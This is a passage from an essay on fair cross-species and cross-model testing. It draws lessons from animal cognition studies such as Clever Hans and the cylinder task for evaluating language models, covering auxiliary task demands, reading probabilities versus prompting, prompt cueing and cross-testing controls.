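Giving every species the same task puts their scores on a common scale and prevents a researcher who is fond of chimpanzees from adjusting their task until they pass. MacLean and colleagues did this in 2014, giving two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal that had learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder had to do the same with a transparent one, instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the other, an animal that had found food in the same place several times watched the experimenter move it, and then had to resist searching the old place. Species with larger brains tended to do better. The researchers probably couldn't have found this pattern with 36 separately adapted tasks.

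Critics argued that the tests required more than self-control. An animal watching someone move food has to follow a human hand, which may be easier for monkeys and apes than for birds. In 2016, Jelbert, Taylor and Gray found that New Caledonian crows were more likely to pass if they had practised following food as a person moved it than if they had practised an unrelated choice task. That year, Kabadayi and colleagues reported that ravens did as well as great apes on the cylinder test, despite their much smaller brains.

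Testing more species would not solve the problem with the hand. If the task is harder for birds, and birds generally have smaller brains than primates, the flaw in the task will produce a convincing correlation between brain size and performance in a large sample. An advantage of the standard task is still that everyone knows exactly what each species did, which allowed Jelbert and her co-workers to identify the demand and train for it.

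### Unequal tests of apes and children

Two species can be given the same task under different conditions. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, objected in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007) that many comparisons of apes with children had this problem. The children interacted with a member of their own species, often with a parent close by, while the apes interacted with a member of another species, often through a barrier. The apes had also grown up in captivity, which Boesch thought a poor substitute for the forest, while the children had grown up in ordinary human homes. Any of these differences could have lowered the apes' scores.

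Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008) that the data did not support the claim that captivity stunts apes' cognitive skills. They agreed that researchers can't test apes and children under exactly the same conditions, but thought that suitable control conditions within each species could make the comparison valid.

Success on a control task rules out only the obstacles that the control shares with the test. Suppose apes fail to find food when a person points to it, but reliably find it when they see the same person hide it. Then neither the barrier nor a lack of interest in the food explains their failure. But they may still pay little attention to gestures from another species, and the control can't rule this out because it involves no gestures. Boesch's general complaint doesn't show that any particular result is wrong, since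 an inequality matters only if it affects the task. Tomasello and Call had themselves taken a more specific objection seriously when they and Hare had chimpanzees compete with each other instead of cooperating with humans.

### Combining standard and adapted tasks

ManyManys is a collaboration that compares very different kinds of animal at many research sites. Alessandroni and colleagues, who belong to it, say that a fair comparison should standardise the core of a task and let the procedure vary with each species' needs and preferences. They consider it promising to test every species twice, first on a task that is as nearly identical as possible across species, as a baseline, and then on a version adapted to that species. The difference between the two scores shows how much the adaptation matters.

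A large collaboration can recruit a specialist on each species, whereas one laboratory may know a lot about monkeys but little about fish. It can also record how its sites differ. ManyPrimates, an earlier collaboration, collected data on apparatus size, social group size and the animals' experience of earlier tests, and included them in the analysis.

Alessandroni and colleagues describe an approach they hope to test, and they don't say which score should count when the two tasks rank the species differently. For the fictitious models, the two stages would lead back to the original dilemma, with B ahead on the common prompt and A ahead on the adapted ones. They warn that researchers competing to publish on "clever" animals sometimes adjust their definitions so that a favoured species passes. This is a good reason to agree on what counts as the core of a task before seeing any scores.

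### Five principles for testing language models

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend five principles from research on animals to people who test language models:

1. Design controls with an adversarial attitude. Chimpanzees in one early study chose the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but further tests revealed that they had learned 17 separate rules instead of the general idea of matching.
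2. Vary the materials. Pigeons memorised the answers to a matching task that used 24 pictures, but learned a general rule when there were up to 768.
3. Study the kinds of failure as well as their number. A single score can't show which features of a problem cause trouble.
4. Keep behaviour separate from the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, which biologists can call "functional" teaching without assuming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn.
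5. Meet the organism where it is, while noting its limitations. Fish should not have to ride bicycles, and a model may need a carefully designed prompt.

Rane and colleagues add a caution to the third principle against reading human biases into failures. They cite Morgan's Canon, a rule that favours simpler explanations.

Rane and colleagues try out the principles on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They test transitive inference, the ability to work out that A is bigger than C when told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. They gave GPT-4o the order of each neighbouring pair in a ranking of seven items, then asked it about all the pairs. It was right 97% of the time when the items were animals in their true order of size, and 92% when they were random strings of characters. Its accuracy fell to 78% when the animals were in reverse order, contradicting their true sizes.

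Rane and colleagues then used a procedure from animal research that doesn't rely on words such as "bigger". They showed GPT-4o two unrelated words, had it choose one, and told it whether its choice was correct. The words had a hidden order, and the earlier word in each neighbouring pair was always correct. GPT-4o learned each of these pairs within three to five trials. On new pairs of non-neighbouring words, it scored 40%, roughly chance. They conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences.

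The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Goto describes similar experiments in which pigeons chose correctly between new pairs, while adult humans did no better than chance if the procedure kept them from noticing the order. Nobody would infer that the adults were incapable of transitive inference. GPT-4o's low score shows that it did not use the ability in that procedure, but the procedure was designed for subjects without language. It fits the first two principles better than the fifth.

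Some people doubt that the study of animals can tell us much about language models. Models learn from vast quantities of human text and depend heavily on language, so they may be too different from any animal for the comparison to be useful. Rane and colleagues reply that the same methods have already worked for extremely diverse animals, though they admit that the results for models may be less interesting than they expect. Their reply is a good defence of control experiments, which can rule out an explanation of behaviour in any kind of subject. But established tasks pose a risk with models that doesn't arise with animals, because a model trained on human text may have come across descriptions of a classic task and its answers.

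The reply is also less convincing about adapting the tasks. Plotnik and colleagues knew that elephants explore with their trunks before they built a mirror that elephants could touch. Evaluators often have no comparable knowledge of a model, and may find a prompt for it by trying many and keeping the one that scores highest. Sometimes they know enough to do better. Voudouris and colleagues note that language models receive text in tokens, which may contain several digits, and that this makes sums with large numbers harder for them. The models' scores rise greatly when researchers reduce this problem. An evaluator who separates the digits for this reason can explain why the change should help before seeing any scores.

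## Test demands that hide an ability in language models

Tokenization makes large sums harder for language models because it splits numbers unevenly. Voudouris and colleagues explain that a common number such as 99 or 100 may be a single token, while a rarer number is split into several. A person adding on paper lines up units with units and tens with tens. If a model receives 1234 as "123" and "4", and 567 as one token, it must first work out which digits belong in the same column, which is a demand of the test rather than part of addition.

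### What makes a demand auxiliary

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires that is not part of the ability being tested. According to Millière and Rathkopf, it must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability. In a test of addition, recovering digits from tokens meets both conditions, because scores rise when researchers make the digits easier to recover, and people can add without using tokens.

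Whether a requirement lowers performance depends on who takes the test. A five-year-old may fail a printed test because she can't read the questions, which wouldn't be a problem for a literate adult. Evaluators can't rely on their own experience to judge which requirements will lower a model's performance, since a step that is trivial for people may not be for a model.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish a test's auxiliary demands from its difficulty. In their example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes its demands even if the sums stay the same. An evaluator who replaces large numbers with small ones will probably get higher scores, but the test will no longer measure arithmetic with large numbers.

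Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor, including task demands and limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers. They illustrate computational limits with Huginn, an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before producing any text. One test item describes someone putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement, Huginn gives "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more rounds, it gives the higher probability to "glow sticks", the correct answer, although the question and the model's parameters haven't changed. Huginn is a counterexample to the linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 argument that a language model's failures directly reflect its competence because extra time and resources are of no use to it. Any model that does better when it writes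 out a chain of thought is also a counterexample.

The third kind is interference between mechanisms inside the model. The small networks that learned modular addition had this problem until later training removed the answers they had memorised. An evaluator can't remove it by rewording the question and may not discover it without examining the network's internals.

### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

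Multiplying the probabilities that a language model assigns to successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence:

*P*(*w*₁, …, *wₙ*) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*wₙ* | *w*₁, …, *wₙ*₋₁)

An evaluator can test a model's grammar by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". Alternatively, she can put both sentences in a prompt, ask which is better English, and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "1" or "2" as the answer. The second method adds a demand because the model must also interpret the question and report a judgement.

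Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking a model a question with reading the probabilities it assigns to words. They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judged whether single sentences were grammatical, and picked the grammatical sentence from a pair. The two grammar experiments used 735 sentence pairs. Hu and Levy tried three ways of asking in each experiment, and reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest model, which predicted last words best when the prompt called it a helpful writing assistant. The answers also matched the probabilities less well the further the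 question was from predicting the next word.

These models are now outdated, and Hu and Levy tested them without worked examples. Developers train current models extensively to answer questions, so a question about two short sentences is probably a much smaller obstacle for these models. The experiments still show that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the grammar.

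Evaluators can't always read a model's probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its models. An evaluator who compares open models with commercial ones may have to test them all by asking questions, or else use the less demanding method of reading probabilities for only some.

### Demands that cost weaker models more

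If an auxiliary demand lowered every model's score equally, a common setup would still rank the models correctly. Hu and Frank suspected that it would lower weaker models' scores more, as it does with young children. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, none of them trained further after pretraining.

In two of the four tasks, completing patterns of digits and solving trick questions, the less demanding version let the model choose between given answers, while the other made it produce one. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, not the $3 that comes to mind. In the other two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and recognising grammatical sentences, Hu and Frank compared reading the model's probabilities with asking the model.

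Hu and Frank call the difference between a model's results on the two versions of a task the "demand gap". The gap was smaller in larger models for digit patterns, word prediction and grammar. For the trick questions, the trend was not statistically significant, and in the Pythia family of models the gap hardly changed with size on several tasks. They also tested one model at ten stages of its training, on digit patterns and word prediction. The model's abilities appeared earlier in training on the less demanding version.

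Suppose a small model recognises 70% of grammatical sentences and a large one 80% when the evaluator reads their probabilities. If asking the models directly instead lowers the small model's score by 15 points and the large one's by only 2, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 23. More than half of that gap then comes from asking rather than reading probabilities, even though both models received the same prompt.

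The results for digit patterns are harder to interpret because a model without the ability will sometimes guess the right answer from a list but will almost never produce it unaided. Weak models would therefore show a large demand gap even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar and word-prediction results don't have this problem, because guessing gives 50% with either method on grammar, and Hu and Frank measured word prediction by the probability of the correct word. These two sets of results are better evidence that task demands hide more ability in weaker models.

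### Nested grammar with and without examples

Comparisons between models and people can have the same flaw. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether models match verbs to nouns when one clause sits inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", for example, the inner verb "holds" must agree with "man". They compared the probabilities that four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave to the right and wrong verb forms. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when the sentence had no phrase like "near the cabinet". When it had one, and the nouns on both sides of "man" were plural ("keys" and "cabinets"), they preferred the wrong form more than half the time. In an earlier experiment with Italian sentences, people had also found the inner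 verb harder, but they did better than chance.

Andrew Lampinen objected in 2023 that the test conditions were unequal. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people may also need some practice to do well on the hardest sentences.

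The examples may have shown the models what was wanted or taught them something about nested clauses. The training that people received may also have done either, so Lampinen's comparison is fairer either way. His result is some evidence against Hu and Levy's suggestion that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to isolated sentences. Lakretz and colleagues had used such probabilities and seem to have underestimated what models can do. Perhaps a sentence on its own gives a model too little sign that the text to come will be carefully grammatical.

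### When a change of wording only shifts the answers

An evaluator who finds that a new wording raises scores may conclude that the old wording contained an auxiliary demand. A recent study of false beliefs shows why she should be careful about drawing that conclusion. In a false-belief test, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it. The correct answer is that the first character will look in the old place if she was away during the move and in the new place if she saw it.

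Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 open-weight models 192 variants of this test, made from 12 stories. Half the variants ended with what the character thinks ("thinks the book is in the") and half with what she does ("goes to get the book from the"). Kouwenhoven and colleagues recorded which of the two places the model considered more probable. These are the results for one of the models, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, at the end of its initial training:

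| Wording | Correct when the character missed the move | Correct when the character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 94% | 19% |
| "goes to get" | 54% | 90% |

What the character had seen made much more difference to this model's answers with "goes to get", the wording with the lower false-belief score, than with "thinks". With "goes to get", the model chose the old place 54% of the time when the character had missed the move and 10% of the time when she had seen it. With "thinks", the figures were 94% and 81%. Anyone who looked only at the false-belief scores in the middle column would conclude instead that "goes to get" had hidden an ability that "thinks" revealed.

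Most of the models showed the same pattern to some degree. Instruction training weakened it somewhat, and reasoning training strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often use "thinks" for mistaken beliefs, and that models learn this association. To test this, they calculated the difference in another OLMo 2 model's internal state between the two wordings, then added it while the model processed stories with "goes to get". The model then did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as if the prompt had contained "thinks".

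People have a similar bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, found that the wording affected people about as much as it affected a typical model, but what the character had seen affected people far more.

Higher scores after rewording are therefore not enough to show that the rewording removed a demand. The evaluator should also test the new wording on items where a simple bias would give the wrong answer, such as the true-belief stories.

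### Is counting part of analogy?

In all these cases, researchers largely agreed on what ability they were testing, but they disagreed about this in a dispute over letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved most types of these problems better than the average student, and inferred that it could reason by analogy.

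Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 was repeating its training data. Their paper, *Response*, repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet printed in the prompt, and GPT-3 did considerably worse than people. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) extended the test to alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters moved, and to invented alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and both did worse on the unfamiliar alphabets.

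Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled alphabet had added an auxiliary demand. One of their problems uses an alphabet containing the stretches "k w b f z t" and "q a h v g m". If "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", the last letter has moved two places, so "k w b f" should change to "k w b t". Webb and colleagues argued that solving this requires converting letters into positions, and that language models count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run programs, which it used to look up the positions. It then solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people did. In nine of its mistakes, it had wrongly assumed a step of one without using a program to measure it.

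When GPT-4 could run programs, it also usually wrote out its reasoning, whereas without them it had to answer with no explanation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra computation this reasoning allowed. To find out, Webb and colleagues would have needed a third condition in which GPT-4 could reason at length but not run programs.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the problems require counting. They argue that a solver doesn't need to know that "b" is the sixth letter, only what it means for one letter to follow another in the new alphabet. GPT-4 seemed to meet this requirement. When they tested it on shuffled alphabets, it always gave the correct next letter and nearly always the correct previous one. Millière and Rathkopf take a middle position. They argue that people might not number the letters but still have to track how many steps to take, which is easier for someone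 who can look back at the alphabet on the page.

An evaluator could test whether counting lowers GPT-4's score by printing each letter's position beside it and seeing whether the score rises without any programs. But no experiment can show whether counting is independent of analogical reasoning, because that depends on what analogical reasoning means. Evaluators could reasonably test either of two abilities under that name. One is recognising that two changes are of the same kind. For that ability, finding the letters is an auxiliary demand, and GPT-4 may be given help with it. The other is working out relations in unfamiliar material without help. Finding out which letter follows "v" is part of that ability, so a program that does so takes over part of the task.

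Later models have largely overcome the original difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 problems with a shuffled alphabet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, solved 99% of the problems with steps of one place and 97% of those with steps of two. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 59% and 30%. People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues had solved 51.5% of the problems with steps of two. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with steps of one, compared with 90.5% for the Chinese model Kimi-K3. Long and colleagues varied the reasoning setting only for GPT-5.4, so the other models might also have done better at a different setting.

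GLM-5.3 scored low and had difficulty with two-step problems. An evaluator could call this difficulty a failure of analogy or a failure of counting, and her choice would affect how she ranks the model. As with tests of animals, she should make that choice before seeing any scores. She can write down which steps a model must do itself and which it may have help with, then offer every model the same help.

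## Cueing: when the prompt supplies the answer

Cueing occurs when a tester unintentionally gives the subject information about the right answer. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to answer questions by tapping his hoof.

### How Clever Hans found the answers

Many people suspected Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, of trickery. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that Hans could also answer when von Osten was away, and that a 1904 investigation concluded that Hans's abilities were genuine.

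The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes in *Clever Hans* how he found the real explanation. He first compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the question when both men knew the sum. Pfungst also put large blinkers on Hans and had him tap numbers with the questioner in or out of view.

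| Test | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

| Test | Correct when Hans saw the questioner | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number, with large blinkers | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

The first three tests showed that Hans needed a person who knew the answer, and the blinkers showed that he had to see that person. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up slightly when Hans reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. He responded accurately up to three and a half metres away but never beyond four and a half.

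Pfungst then made the movements on purpose and showed that a questioner who knew the signals could get Hans to tap any number. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

Some of the earlier controls had been misleading. The blinkers von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans was right in 72% of these doubtful cases. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have found Hans right in about half of all such tests and inferred that he didn't need to see the questioner. Testing Hans in von Osten's absence didn't remove the cues either, because other people who knew the answer made the same movements.

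Von Osten seems to have been entirely sincere. He believed that Hans could hear questions he only thought, and he tested this by trying to block the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong when von Osten thought he had blocked it, and all 28 right when he thought he hadn't. Pfungst found that Hans could answer correctly either way. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, meaning that von Osten's expectations affected the signals he gave and so produced strong evidence for a false theory, despite his careful records.

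Hans also had a real skill for detecting movements so small that people who watched Pfungst work with him never noticed them. But this skill was no use for doing sums, because the questioner had to know the answer already.

### Handlers who expected to find drugs

Cueing may also affect working dogs. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested 18 teams, each with a handler and a dog trained to find drugs, explosives or both. They used a church because it had probably never contained drugs or explosives (UC Davis, 2011). They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark a scent's location in two of them. None of the rooms contained a target scent. One room had only the paper, one had only hidden food and toys as decoys for the dogs, one had the paper and decoys in the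 same place, and one had neither.

Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false, and only 21 searches had no alerts, according to the trade publication AviationPros. In the rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. The paper had more influence than the sausages and tennis balls, although it meant something only to the handlers. It mainly affected where they reported alerts, since the average number did not differ significantly between rooms.

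These results don't prove that the handlers cued their dogs. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) point out in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* that the original researchers recorded the handlers' calls, not the dogs' behavior. A handler who expected a scent might have mistaken an ordinary sniff for an alert. Lit herself wanted the experiment repeated with video recordings.

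DeChant and colleagues filmed 20 professional and 39 sport teams searching three areas. The first two contained a scent and the last did not. Telling about half the handlers that there were two scents in total made no detectable difference to the number of false alerts. However, the informed handlers said afterwards that they had expected a scent in the last area about as much as the uninformed handlers had, so the experiment had little chance of showing whether a difference in expectation affects false alerts.

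An evaluator's expectations can affect a language model's results too. She may put information about the answer into the prompt, or she may mark vague answers generously because she expects the model to answer correctly. Hiding the model's name from whoever marks the answers helps prevent generous marking, but it doesn't keep information about the answer out of the prompt.

### Four ways a tailored prompt can carry the answer

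The most obvious way a prompt can supply the answer is through a task-specific hint. Suppose the evaluator notices that A often fails to convert miles into kilometres, so she adds a reminder to A's prompt. If 30 of the 100 tasks depend on this conversion, she has pointed out the step A is likely to miss in those tasks. She might sincerely call the reminder a clarification. A harness can also contain hints, especially one written for a particular game.

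Worked examples can also give too much away. *HANS, are you clever?* (Ranaldi and Zanzotto, 2023) warns that an example very close to the test question may produce a Clever Hans effect. If the example is about a train that covers 120 miles in two hours and the test question is about one that covers 180 miles in three, the model can copy the calculation and change the numbers.

Examples in a prompt can hint at the answers even if they don't closely resemble any one question, because a test's questions may share patterns that its designers didn't intend. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple statistical classifiers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The classifiers used only superficial features, such as which words and word pairs appeared in a question, so they could not reason about it. On several benchmarks they still predicted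 the right answers to new questions much better than chance. Some language models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether the models relied on the same patterns. A model might learn these patterns from a prompt that contains many examples from such a benchmark.

A third way is to choose the prompt by its score on the test items. Even if the evaluator writes no hints, she learns something from each score about which prompts happen to produce the right answers. If she tries many prompts on A but only one on B, A gains an advantage, because the best of its prompts owes part of its score to luck, as the best prompt did for the model that guessed at random. In practice, different prompts tend to succeed on the same items, which reduces the effect.

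*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) compares the best prompt, picked by its score on a large set of extra examples, with prompts picked using only the few examples the model was supposed to learn from. The best prompt scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher on average. Using it often made a smaller model look better than a larger one whose prompt had been chosen without the extra examples. Some of this difference reflects prompts that really are better, so it isn't a direct measure of luck. But a comparison that allows the extra examples for only one model is unfair.

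Finally, a person can steer the model while it works. *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the argument that prompt engineers may inadvertently coax out the correct answer, as Hans's questioners did. Suppose a model guesses at random on questions with four options, and the evaluator asks "Are you sure?" whenever it is wrong. If the model then guesses among the other three, its expected score rises from 25% to 50%. If the evaluator instead asks after every answer, and the model always switches, the expected score stays at 25%. The question raises the score only in the first case, because there it reveals that the answer was wrong.

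### What inspection can and cannot reveal

Only the last of these closely resembles what happened to Hans. His questioner gave a separate signal for each question, when Hans reached the right number. A fixed prompt is the same for all 100 tasks, so it can't signal each answer in this way. To supply the answers, it must contain something like an answer key, a method, or a pattern that holds across many of the tasks.

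Cues are also much easier to look for in a prompt than in research on animals, because a prompt is written down. Pfungst had to watch lively men for movements that lasted a fraction of a second, but an evaluator can reread A's prompt, show it to a colleague and run it again with one word changed. If she publishes it, her critics can look for hints too. A conversation in which someone steers the model is just as easy to check if she keeps a full record.

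But reading a prompt does not always reveal how it works. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for prompts that seem unrelated to the task but still change a model's answers. Some raised accuracy, often by more than general-purpose prompting methods did, and others lowered it. Prompts about primacy made models choose the first option more often than a direct instruction to choose it did. Such a prompt would raise scores on a test where the first option was usually correct, even without mentioning the options.

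The order of the answer options can greatly change a model's score. When Ranaldi and Zanzotto put the right answer first in every question of a science benchmark, the score of Alpaca, an early open model, rose from 36.2% to 47.9%. When they put it last, the score fell to 27%. An evaluator can protect against this by shuffling the options, which is easier than working out whether a prompt makes a model prefer the first one.

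### Controls for cueing

The simplest precaution is to have someone who hasn't seen the test items write the prompts. She receives a description of the ability and some practice items, while a colleague keeps the test items. This corresponds to Pfungst's tests in which the questioner didn't know the answer. The precaution prevents her from writing hints about particular items, but it is hard to arrange for a well-known benchmark, because she may have already seen its items. A language model she uses to draft the prompt may also have been trained on the benchmark.

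She also needs separate items for choosing among the prompts. For example, she could use 200 items to develop and compare prompts, then run the best one once on the 100 test items. If she revises the prompt after seeing the result, those 100 items have become development items, and she needs new ones for the final score. This keeps luck in the choice of prompt from raising the final score, but it doesn't remove patterns that the two sets share. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained classifiers that succeeded on items they had never seen, because the new items contained the same patterns.

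Using too few development items can cause the opposite error, understating what the model can do, because even a fair way of choosing a prompt may miss a good one. In the experiments in *True Few-Shot Learning*, two standard methods of choosing a prompt using a handful of examples closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one.

The evaluator can find out which parts of a prompt matter by removing them one at a time. Suppose A's prompt consists of an instruction about the answer format, two worked examples and a reminder about units. If A's score falls from 80 to 45 without the reminder, and barely changes when she removes any other part, the reminder may be a cue. The fall doesn't prove it, because removing a harmless instruction about the format could also lower the score that much. She still has to decide whether converting units is part of the ability she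 is testing.

Removing one part at a time can also miss a cue. If either worked example is enough to give away the method, removing just one makes no difference. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that, in tests of 16 models, small changes such as the choice of animals mentioned in a prompt affected whether a model picked 5 or 7, or how it answered a question about a moral dilemma. Strong effects generally came from many weak cues together rather than one influential cue. The results are a reason to remove parts in groups as well as singly, though they don't show that such cues raise test scores, because these questions have no correct answer. The evaluator can also add the suspicious part to the common prompt to see whether it raises the score there, just as Pfungst gave the signals deliberately.

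Another control replaces the tailored prompt with one of equal length that has no useful content or gives misleading instructions. This shows whether the content matters or whether any extra text would have helped. Earlier experiments found that the content often didn't matter. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) found that when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, they did about equally well with instructive, misleading and irrelevant prompts, and better with any of these than with no instructions. Someone who compared only the instructive prompt with no prompt would have concluded that the models benefited from understanding the task.

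Those models are several years old. A current model may score lower with a misleading prompt because it follows the instructions. Irrelevant text is then the more useful comparison, but *Spurious Prompts* shows that it can have effects of its own, so the evaluator should try several irrelevant prompts.

### Cross-testing A and B

Cross-testing means running every model under every model's tailored setup. The fictitious table contains a full cross-test. Compared with the common prompt, A's prompt raises A's score by 40 and lowers B's by 2, while B's prompt raises B's score by 10 and A's by 2.

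These figures are evidence against the suspicion that A's prompt plainly states answers. Suppose the prompt contained the answers to the 40 additional tasks that A solves with it. B fails 40% of all tasks under the common prompt, so if the two models' difficulties are unrelated, it would fail about 16 of those 40 and could gain about 16 points by copying the answers. B would then score about 76 with A's prompt, but it scores 58.

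However, B may have already solved all 40 of those tasks under the common prompt, in which case seeing the answers couldn't improve its score on them. The totals don't rule this out, so the evaluator must compare the results task by task. If B failed 16 of the 40 under the common prompt and still fails them with A's prompt, that prompt is much less likely to state the answers plainly. She should also check that B can use an answer when it gets one, by giving it a prompt that contains an answer key.

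Cross-testing can't exclude a cue that only A can use. For example, A's training data may have included the benchmark under a distinctive heading that A's prompt happens to reproduce. A might then give memorised answers, while the heading wouldn't help B. Clever Hans would have passed this kind of cross-test. Another horse in front of von Osten would presumably not have known when to stop tapping, so observers could have wrongly concluded that von Osten wasn't giving the answer away.

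Tasks written after A's training ended are a better test of this possibility. If the prompt still raises A's score by about 40 on these tasks, memorised answers can't explain the gain. If the gain disappears, memorised answers probably explain the gain on the original tasks, unless the new tasks differ in some other way.

A prompt that helps both models isn't necessarily a cue. The common prompt may have left the answer format unclear, and both models may do better with a prompt that explains it. Cross-testing shows which models a prompt helps, but the other controls are needed to find out why.

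### Who should benefit from fair help?

Educational testers have tried to judge whether help is fair by looking at who benefits from it. Students with disabilities or still learning the language of the test sometimes receive accommodations such as large print, extra time or a person who reads the questions aloud. The "interaction hypothesis" holds that an appropriate accommodation raises the scores of students who need it but not those of other students. Large print, for instance, should help a student with poor eyesight in a mathematics test and make no difference to her classmates. If an accommodation raises everyone's score, it may give those who receive it an unfair advantage.

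The committee behind the National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004) commissioned Sireci, Li and Scarpati to review the evidence. For their review, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, they found more than 150 studies and examined the 40 that measured effects on scores. Of 14 experiments on students with disabilities, they list six as supporting the hypothesis, two as partly supporting it and six as not supporting it.

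Even some of the supporting experiments don't fit the hypothesis as originally stated. In one, packages of accommodations raised the scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, and those of other students by about half as much. Across the studies, Sireci and colleagues found that all groups usually gained, but the students the help was meant for generally gained more. They therefore proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis, which requires only that those students gain more than others.

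They also argue that an accommodation can be fair even if it helps everyone, because the standard conditions may be too strict for everyone. Most of the tests they reviewed were not supposed to measure speed, yet students without disabilities also did better with extra time, so it may make sense to give everyone more time. Similarly, if a clearer answer format helps both A and B, an evaluator could put it in the common prompt.

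Some results suggest that help can inflate scores. In a study of Kentucky's state tests, students with intellectual disabilities who received accommodations sometimes scored higher than students without disabilities, which the researchers considered implausible. The accommodations included adults paraphrasing questions and writing down students' answers. These adults had many chances to give away part of an answer, although the scores don't show that any did.

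A's prompt helps A greatly and B not at all, which fits the original hypothesis almost perfectly. But testers of students usually have some evidence of need besides the test score, such as an eye examination. If the evaluator's only evidence that A needs the prompt is A's higher score, her argument is circular. A cue that only A can use would produce the same pattern. Need is hard to judge even with students. In two of the experiments, teachers recommended accommodations for many students who did not benefit from them.

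The hypothesis is more useful when the evaluator can identify the obstacle beforehand. Suppose A receives long numbers in uneven tokens, while B receives each digit as its own token. She can predict that putting spaces between the digits will help A more than B, and that it will help A add long numbers but not single digits, which have nothing to separate. The second prediction is easy to check because she can run a language model on the same items with and without the spaces, and the first run won't affect the second. A hidden answer key would be unlikely to produce both patterns, unless it covered only the long sums and only A could read it.

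## Lean and rich readings of success and failure

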